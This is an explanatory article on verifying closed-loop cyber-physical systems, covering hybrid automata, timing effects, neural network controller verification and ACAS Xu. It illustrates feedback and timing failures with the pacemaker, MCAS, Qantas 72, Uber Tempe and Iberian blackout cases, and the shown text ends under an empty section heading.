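# Verifying closed-loop cyber-physical systems: failures from feedback, timing and environment

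## What is a closed-loop cyber-physical system, and what does it mean to verify one?

A cyber-physical system combines software with a physical process, and the two act on each other over time. Examples include cars, aircraft, robots, pacemakers and a room with a digital thermostat. The software measures something and computes an action, the physical process responds, and the response affects what the software measures next, forming a closed loop. Verifying such a system means showing that the whole loop meets a stated requirement, which is different from checking that the software gives a sensible output for each input.

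The terms come from control engineering, and a heated room illustrates them. The plant is the physical process under control, here the air in the room. A sensor measures the plant's condition, here its temperature. The controller uses the readings to choose an action, "heater on" or "heater off", and the actuator, here the heater and its switch, carries it out. The environment is everything else that affects the plant, such as the weather, an open window or guests. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of research on such systems, treats sensing, decision, actuation and environment as parts of one system.

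The system being verified has to include the controller's surroundings, because requirements are mostly about things outside the controller. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a test vehicle that must not collide with pedestrians. Meeting that requirement depends as much on the pedestrians as on the vehicle, so nobody can verify it by reading the vehicle's software.

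### The thermostat as a hybrid automaton

Two kinds of change go on in a heated room. The temperature drifts smoothly, while the heater jumps between on and off. A hybrid automaton is a model that holds both: it has a finite number of modes, a differential equation in each mode, and rules for switching between modes. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, uses a thermostat as his first example, with x for the temperature in degrees:

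| Mode | Rate of change of x | May switch once | Must switch by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −0.1x | x is below 19 | x = 18 |
| On | 5 − 0.1x | x is above 21 | x = 22 |

The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and cools along the curve 20e^(−0.1t), passing 19 degrees after about 0.5 time units and reaching 18 after about 1.05. The heater comes on at some point between those two times. The temperature then climbs towards 50 degrees, but the second rule forces the heater off by the time the room reaches 22 degrees, and the cycle starts again.

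The automaton uses both "may" and "must" to leave the exact moment of switching open, because real thermostats are imprecise. The table therefore describes infinitely many possible temperature histories, and any claim about the automaton is a claim about all of them. For example, we can prove that the temperature always stays between 18 and 22. It can fall only in the Off mode, which must end by the time the temperature reaches 18, and rise only in the On mode, which must end by the time it reaches 22. This proof is complete, but it applies only to the room as the table describes it.

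The state of a system is everything one needs to know at a given moment to work out what can happen next. For the thermostat, the state is the temperature and the current mode. A trajectory is the path the state follows over time from one starting state.

### The general form

Most controllers do more than flip a switch. In general the state x is a list of numbers (position, speed, tilt and so on), u is the controller's action, w is the disturbance from the environment, and the plant obeys

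x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where x′ is the rate of change of the state and f stands for the physics. The controller is a function, call it π, from measured states to actions. A digital controller does not apply π continuously, however. It measures at instants t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, one control period apart, and keeps each action constant until the next instant:

u(t) = π(x(t_k)) from t_k until t_(k+1).

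This scheme is called sample-and-hold, and between two sampling instants the plant keeps changing without correction. Suppose the thermostat above takes a reading only once per time unit and turns the heater off at the first reading above 21. A reading of 20.9 leaves the heater on, and by the next reading the room has reached about 23.7 degrees. This exceeds the 22-degree limit, even though the switching threshold has not changed.

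Whether a model holds the control signal constant between updates can change the verification result. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes this year's round of a friendly competition between tools that verify closed loops with neural network controllers. In one benchmark, a network controls a pendulum by issuing a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holding it until the next update. Three tools proved that this sampled loop meets its requirement. A fourth, immrax, cannot represent the hold, so it modeled the same network as reacting continuously and found a run that breaks the requirement. The continuous loop failed even though it reacts faster, so it is risky to assume that a result for one version applies to the other.

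The equations still assume that an action takes effect at the instant of the measurement it is based on. Real systems have a delay between the two, called latency. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, analyze a water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 inches per second with it off, and the pump responds 2 seconds after the signal. Their controller signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5. The level therefore peaks at 12 inches and falls as low as 1, so the design is correct but has no margin. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the level would pass both limits.

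Delays also vary from one sample to the next, and this variation is called jitter. *Control Loop Timing Analysis Using TrueTime and Jitterbug* separates the delay before a measurement from the delay between measurement and action, and both can vary when several tasks share a processor. Engineers often state jitter as a fraction of the control period; *On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter* (2025) gives 10 percent as a typical requirement in the car industry.

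### Safety and reach-avoid requirements

A safety requirement specifies a set of unsafe states that the system must never enter, whichever permitted state it starts in and whatever disturbances occur within the stated bounds. Safety was the most common guarantee in the 104 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed.

In another of Henzinger's examples, such a requirement becomes a design question about how long a controller may take to respond. A train signals its approach 1,000 metres before a level crossing. The controller then takes up to u seconds to order the gate down, and the gate swings through 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The system is unsafe whenever the train is within 10 metres of the gate and the gate is not fully closed. The train may travel at anything from 30 to 50 metres per second, and at top speed it covers the first 990 metres in 19.8 seconds. The gate needs 10 seconds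 to close, so u can be at most 9.8 seconds. This calculation is easy because the fastest train is obviously the worst case. In a plant with a dozen interacting variables, the worst case usually isn't obvious, and most of the effort goes into finding it.

A system that never moves may be safe but useless, so a reach-avoid requirement adds a goal. Every trajectory must stay out of the unsafe set and reach a target set, normally by a deadline. In one benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues, a robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle spanning 1 to 2 on both axes, and must be within half a unit of the origin on each axis after six seconds.

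Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, under which a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, under which a good event eventually happens. One recorded run can refute a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a liveness property, since the good event might still happen later. A deadline makes it possible for a finite recording to show failure. With a deadline of six seconds, a recording of a robot outside the target at six seconds proves that it failed. Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time.

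### Testing, falsification, failure probabilities and proof

People describe a system as "verified" on the strength of quite different activities, and these support quite different conclusions.

Testing means running the loop, in simulation or for real, on chosen or randomly drawn cases and checking each trajectory against the requirement. A pass shows only that the system met the requirement in those cases. Falsification is a form of testing in which an algorithm searches the starting states and disturbances for a trajectory that breaks the requirement, typically by steering towards runs that came close to breaking it. Any such trajectory gives engineers a concrete failure to study, but failures may still exist when the search finds none in the computing time it was given. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*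 (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

Verification can also estimate how often the loop fails when disturbances arrive as they do in practice, which requires a probability distribution over the disturbances. The failure probability is then the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 for runs that break the requirement and 0 for the others. Regulators can use this kind of number, and it allows a system with rare failures to count as acceptable. However, any error in the distribution carries over to the estimate. For example, a thermostat study that assumes people seldom open windows in January will give the wrong failure probability for a household that opens them often.

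A proof covers all trajectories, including those nobody thought to simulate. The arguments for the thermostat and the level crossing were proofs of this kind. However, a proof needs a mathematical model of the loop, and its conclusion is about that model. Corso and colleagues note that exhaustive methods often struggle with large systems, so searching and sampling are frequently the only feasible options. In their survey, they use "formal verification" only for proof and call the other methods "validation".

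### Sound and complete methods

A proof method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe, and complete if it proves every safe model safe. No method is both for hybrid automata in general. Alur and colleagues note that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system can reach a given state, even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode.

Most verification tools are sound but not complete. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the loop can reach and usually many that it can't. If this set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the loop may still never reach them, so the result is "unknown". Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, lists the possible answers to a verification query on a neural network as yes, no and unsure.

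Failing to prove that a system is safe is not by itself evidence that it is dangerous. Someone who knew only that a proof attempt had failed could not distinguish between three of the cases that Sasaki and colleagues report.

The first is a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, that must climb to a set altitude and stay there. The tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full range of starting states, and could prove the requirement only after shrinking that range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. CORA proved it for the full range in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in just under an hour after splitting the range into 1,024 pieces. The controller therefore did meet its requirement, but JuliaReach's approximation was too coarse to prove it.

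Three tools showed that the system in the airplane benchmark can leave its permitted region. JuliaReach found a trajectory that does so within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. An ordinary simulation advances in small numerical steps and accumulates small errors, so a simulated violation might be an artefact. CORA therefore repeats any violating run with set-based computation before it reports a failure.

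No tool has yet determined whether the controller in a spacecraft-docking benchmark is safe over the full starting set. The simulations look fine, but the set of states CORA computes grows uncontrollably over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, which makes the condition nonlinear in the state variables. The starting set may add to the difficulty. It allows a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so a computed set that is only slightly too large will exceed the limit.

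### What a learned controller changes

The proof for the thermostat was short because we could read its rules in the table and reason directly from the 18 and the 22. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, with numerical weights set by training. The weights contain no explicit rule such as "brake when the gap is under 50 metres". Everett names this lack of interpretability as a common concern, along with the networks' possible overconfidence in situations that their training data does not support.

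Even if no one can interpret the network, all of its weights are available, so the competition tools can propagate whole sets of states through its arithmetic. However, they have no human insight into why the controller works to help them locate the worst case. The network's output also influences its next input, so, as Everett explains, any imprecision in the computed outputs compounds from step to step.

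The other change is in the controller's objective. An engineer writes a thermostat rule with the temperature limits in mind, whereas a training procedure improves a score that is hardly ever the safety requirement itself. The network in the airplane benchmark was trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to reproduce the actions of an existing controller on a set of examples. It could match those examples closely and still produce a bad trajectory from another starting state. Reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards for good runs, typically optimises an average over runs, but a safety requirement applies to every run.

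Training can make a neural network controller easier to verify. For the robot with the square obstacle, Sasaki and colleagues compare a network from standard reinforcement learning with one trained on whole sets of states instead of individual points. CORA proved both controllers correct, taking 412 seconds for the standard one and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach verified only the set-trained one.

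## How have feedback, timing and surroundings caused real failures?

Closed-loop systems have failed in service as well as in benchmarks, and investigators have reconstructed some failures to within a fraction of a second. Five well-documented cases come from medicine, aviation, road traffic and the power grid. In each case, software or equipment responded to its inputs largely as its designers had intended. The harm came from the response's effect on the next inputs, its timing, or the surrounding conditions.

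### A pacemaker and a heart that drive each other

In a healthy heart, an electrical signal starts in an upper chamber, the atrium, and a fraction of a second later reaches a lower chamber, the ventricle, which pumps the blood. A dual-chamber pacemaker replaces this connection when it fails. The device senses the atrial signal, waits a set time and then stimulates the ventricle, unless the ventricle has already contracted.

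In some patients, signals can also travel backwards, from the ventricle to the atrium. The pacemaker therefore ignores atrial signals for a set time after each ventricular beat. Suppose that this time is 200 milliseconds, that the delay before stimulation is 150 milliseconds, and that a backward signal takes 250 milliseconds to arrive. The following can then happen:

1. The ventricle produces an extra beat by itself, which is common and usually harmless.
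2. The signal travels backwards and reaches the atrium after 250 milliseconds, when the pacemaker has been sensing again for 50.
3. The pacemaker registers an atrial signal and stimulates the ventricle 150 milliseconds later.
4. The stimulated beat sends another signal backwards, and the cycle continues from step 2.

Each round takes 400 milliseconds, so the heart beats 150 times a minute, even if the person is sitting still. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia. An upper rate limit of 120 beats a minute would only lengthen each round to 500 milliseconds and slow the heart to 120.

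Tested alone, the pacemaker works: it delivers a stimulus 150 milliseconds after a tester sends it an atrial signal. The heart alone would also have returned to its normal rhythm after the extra beat. The failure occurs only when the two are connected, so Jiang, Pajic and colleagues verified them together in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012). They wrote the pacemaker's rules as timed automata, which are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks, and connected them to a heart model that can beat at any moment within set bounds. A model checker, a program that searches every possible run of such a model, could then check requirements on the heart rate. They also studied how the pacemaker can drive an otherwise healthy heart into a dangerously fast rhythm, and modeled the algorithms manufacturers use to correct this.

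One way to break the loop is to detect the repeating pattern and lengthen the ignored period for a single beat. Permanently lengthening the period from 200 to 300 milliseconds would also make the pacemaker ignore the backward signal, but the pacemaker could then not follow the atrium above about 133 beats a minute, and a patient might need a faster rate during exercise.

### MCAS and the repeated correction

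The pacemaker loop can occur without a faulty part. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, the loop began with a false sensor reading. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the flight control software. When the angle of attack got high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. One activation could turn it by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

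On Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two crashes, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators described the resulting cycle in their 2019 final report. MCAS turned the stabilizer, and the captain pressed a switch to turn it back, which also stopped and reset MCAS. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS activated again because the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times in a flight of about 11 minutes.

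A pilot can recover from a single activation, but when activations repeat, the corrections have to cancel them completely. If a pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees too far nose-down after five rounds. Near the end of the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

MCAS would have passed a test that checked each output on its own, because pushing the nose down is the right response to a high angle of attack. Boeing had also tested MCAS with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that such a reading also sets off in a real cockpit.

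The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, which opened the loop, and landed safely. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle gets high.

### Qantas flight 72 and two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Comparing sensors does not always prevent failures. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched down because of one of its three units supplying the angle of attack, even though the other two worked throughout. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, explains how this happened.

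Two minutes before the accident, unit 1 began sending spikes, which were brief false values that it labeled as valid. The flight control computers read all three units every 40 milliseconds and filtered the readings as follows:

- In normal operation, they used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast this value could change.
- If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of the three, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
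- If a unit stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average once, without comparing it to the median and without limiting the change.

On flight 72, a spike from unit 1 made the computers hold the correct value of 2.3 degrees for 1.2 seconds. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. When the hold ended, unit 1 happened to be sending another spike, of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit 2 and obtained about 26 degrees, which would mean the aircraft was about to stall.

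Two protective functions responded to this value, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. In Airbus's simulations, the recorded movements matched a spike that lasted about 400 milliseconds beyond the end of the hold, but the protective functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds because the limit on how fast the value could change slowed its return to normal. During that time, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Less than three minutes later, the computers commanded a second, weaker dive.

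A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have switched to a mode without the function that contributed 4 of the 10 degrees.

The filter correctly handled single spikes, sudden jumps and steady drift, so a test of any one of these would have shown it working. In 2006, the same unit had apparently produced spikes for 30 minutes on another flight, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The failure required a spike to be present exactly 1.2 seconds, or 30 samples, after the start of an earlier one. The ATSB knew of only one such case in more than 28 million flight hours.

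Airbus had introduced the hold to fix a problem that appeared on a test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on the right side of the aircraft were temporarily wrong together and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the left. The engineers chose 1.2 seconds because they considered it the longest the aircraft could safely use an old value while maneuvering. For the same reason, they required a fresh reading before another hold could begin. They knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but they had seen only a few on any one flight.

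### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the same US board that reviewed MCAS, reconstructed how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
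|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
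| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which was crossing. The software could predict a crossing from the movements of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

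The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had included this pause to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. They expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began. She was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before impact, and her phone was streaming a television show. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert in such cases and slow the car only gradually. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

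The one-second pause was probably less important than the lost tracking history. When the pause began, the car was traveling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. The police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph under that limit, even if it had started braking immediately.

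After the crash, Uber revised its software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber reported that when it simulated the crash with the revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and did not hit the pedestrian.

Testing single outputs would have found errors here, since the software never classified her as a pedestrian. But "bicycle" is not a bad label for a person pushing one, and scoring each camera or laser frame separately would not show the effect of switching between labels. If the software had kept one wrong label, it would at least have kept her previous positions. Road testing had not exposed the problem in time either, although Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

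The car's surroundings had also changed because the software now had no backup. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's commands the brakes should follow. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

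### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a feedback loop running through many separately owned machines cut power to most of Spain and Portugal. The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines raise it. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Many generators in Spain were absorbing reactive power that day, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest and caused some of them to disconnect too.

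ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the European association of grid operators, gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The grid frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
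| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The loop separated the Iberian grid from its neighbors in 24 seconds, but the conditions for it had developed earlier. Power had been oscillating across the European grid, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range.

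Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the reactors manually and could not connect the rest in time. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when they reduced their output.

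Spain's voltage limits also left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, whereas Portugal's limit was 420. Generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Some could therefore disconnect while the voltage was still within Spain's limit.

The automatic emergency plans in both countries activated but could not stop the collapse. These plans cut off customers when the frequency falls, to rebalance consumption and generation. But the original problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines and disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power.

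More than 50 million people lost electricity in the blackout of 28 April 2025, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports, and Spain took almost 16 hours to restore supply. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarizes the investigating panel's findings, attributes the collapse to a combination of many interacting factors. A test of one generator would only check that it disconnects to protect itself when the voltage is high. Some component checks could still have helped, since the panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

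### Leveson's accident model and hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed an accident model and an analysis method for failures like these. Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking how parts can break and which combinations of broken parts would cause an accident. Leveson argues that this approach suits simple hardware but overlooks accidents in which parts interact badly.

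Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe, whether because a part broke, something outside disturbed the system, or its parts interacted harmfully. In STAMP, each controller acts on its own model of the process it controls, and that model can be wrong. On flight 72, for example, the computers' value for the angle of attack was 26 degrees when the true angle was about 2.

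STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method based on this model. Analysts list the accidents they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action in the diagram, they ask whether it could be unsafe in one of four ways:

1. The controller does not provide an action that safety requires.
2. The controller provides an action that creates a hazard.
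3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or continues for too long.

The last two concern timing. Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through a false reading, a delay or another controller's action. The five cases fit the scheme like this:

| Case | Unsafe control action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Stimulates the ventricle in response to a signal from its own previous beat | Creates a hazard |
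| 737 MAX | Turns the nose down repeatedly at a normal angle of attack | Creates a hazard |
| Qantas 72 | Commands a dive at a normal angle of attack, and keeps doing so after the spike ends | Creates a hazard; continues too long |
| Tempe | Suppresses emergency braking, then plans a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact | Not provided; too late |
| Iberian grid | Generators disconnect while the grid needs them to hold the voltage down | Creates a hazard |
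| Iberian grid | Staff cannot connect the remaining reactors in time | Too late |

The categories describe an unsafe action, not its cause. The pacemaker's stimulus falls under "creates a hazard", although the loop exists only because a signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the device starts sensing again. So an analyst who considered timing only under the third and fourth questions could miss both this case and flight 72. Analysts also have to consider timing in the final step, when they look for causes.

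Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that examining components separately cannot establish it. The pacemaker case supports this most clearly, because every part of the device worked. In each of the other cases, some component was faulty, badly configured or inaccurate. However, the same faulty Qantas unit had caused no reported change of course in 2006, and the same Lion Air aircraft had landed safely the day before its crash. A component fault contributed to both accidents, but whether the fault led to an accident depended on the rest of the loop.

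Five cases cannot show how common such failures are. Bulusu (2025) writes in *SoK*, a survey of faults in cyber-physical systems, that mismatches between software and its physical surroundings often account for a large portion of real-world failures. The ATSB found no systematic evaluation of how much software design problems in aircraft flight control contribute to accidents and incidents. It also found no strong evidence that flight control systems generally fall short of appropriate safety levels.

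A common objection to STPA is that its results depend on the analyst. The ATSB cites research showing that different engineers produce substantially different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system. STPA gives analysts better prompts, but they still have to draw the control diagram and think of the causes. Early comparisons found that STPA identified more hazardous scenarios than fault trees did, but this does not prove that it finds them all, and in 2011 the ATSB considered the evidence limited.

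Airbus's safety assessment had already listed the unsafe action that occurred on Flight 72, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. Asking Leveson's four questions would therefore have told the engineers little they didn't know. They had missed the sequence of events that could produce the command. The assessment contained only one such scenario, in which two units gave false values at the same time, and put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour. In practice, there was one event in 28 million hours, about 36 times that figure, although a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

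The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the filter responded to every type of input in each mode, and especially when it switched between modes. Doing this would be very difficult for an entire flight control system, but much more feasible for a change to one small algorithm.

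## Why can a controller pass every output test and still be unsafe?

The systematic examination that the ATSB suggested for the Qantas filter can be complete for a small neural network. Software can prove a statement about the output for every input in a range, including the infinitely many that nobody would think to try. A statement of this kind is called an output property, and it has the form

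for every input x in a set X, the output π(x) is in a set Y.

An output property covers a single controller decision and leaves out the plant. But whether an action is safe depends on how the plant responds and what the controller does next, so a controller can satisfy many output properties and still cause a crash. A safety requirement is a closed-loop property, which covers whole trajectories.

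### ACAS Xu and a turn that comes too late

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to prevent mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it issues one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

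The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds, and scores each possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can prove output properties of such networks, and used it to check ten properties. The third, φ3, is that when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network must order a turn. The program proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours of computing.

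Passing φ3 is little evidence that the network prevents collisions, because the network passes by ordering a turn that is too late to help. φ3 covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the system's own aircraft (the ownship) flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. They approach each other at at least 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than 0.93 seconds, before the system makes its next decision. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at about the same altitude. If the aircraft are level, no advisory can prevent one in these cases.

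Katz and colleagues did not present φ3 as proof of safety. They suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to check that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Searching backwards from near-collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the whole loop is safe, with all 45 networks and one decision a second. They made assumptions that favor the system:

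- The sensors are perfect.
- The ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

The real system would also have to cope with noise, delays and maneuvering intruders, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

Their method starts from the near-collisions and works backwards, which is a form of backward reachability:

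1. Divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are level or converging in altitude.
2. For each set, compute the states one second earlier from which the last advisory leads into it.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which the system would really issue that advisory.
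4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If the search gets beyond that range, the system can start from a permitted state and end in a near-collision. If every branch ends before then, the system is safe.

The third step would require infinitely many network runs, so Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The rounding creates a slightly different controller, called the quantized system. Whenever the search found a failure in the quantized system, they replayed it with the original networks. If the original networks avoided the near-collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

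The search usually found a failure of the original system in less than a minute. They describe four of them in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in. |
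| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft were converging in altitude, and the system kept ordering a right turn in the last few seconds. |
| 111 | 390 | The intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right. |

In the fourth case, the advisory flipped even though the geometry hardly changed. The angle to the intruder is measured from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from one end of the scale to the other when the intruder passes directly behind. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision.

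The second case is the most worrying because the system created the danger. The intruder was approaching from behind and would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the ownship had flown straight, according to a rough calculation from the starting positions and speeds. Instead, the system commanded a weak right turn when the intruder was still about 54,500 feet away, and repeated the command more than 40 times. Each turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees and would be harmless by itself.

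One of the ten output properties nearly covered this case. φ6 requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away and well off to the side or behind, and Katz and colleagues had proved it for the same network that ordered the first turn. But φ6 applies only to an intruder flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, and this one was overtaking. A better output property would have caught the turn, but to write it, someone would have had to know already that the turn was dangerous.

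Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they restricted the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the quantized system is safe at these speeds by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The system was unsafe at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the third failure in the table comes from that range.

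The proof does not cover the original networks, because it depends on the rounding. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a near-collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

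Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Developers had evaluated the system with 1.5 million random encounters. In simulations of that size, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions for aircraft at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, for aircraft converging in altitude. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, random simulation found no near-collisions with the ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a same-altitude case at 882 feet per second.

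These findings apply to an early prototype. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that ACAS Xu uses certified lookup tables in operation. Neural networks are only a proposed replacement. The original networks have also been hard to analyze without rounding. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) judged the full problem too hard for the tools of the time and proposed a series of easier benchmarks leading up to it.

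### The same networks with a different pilot

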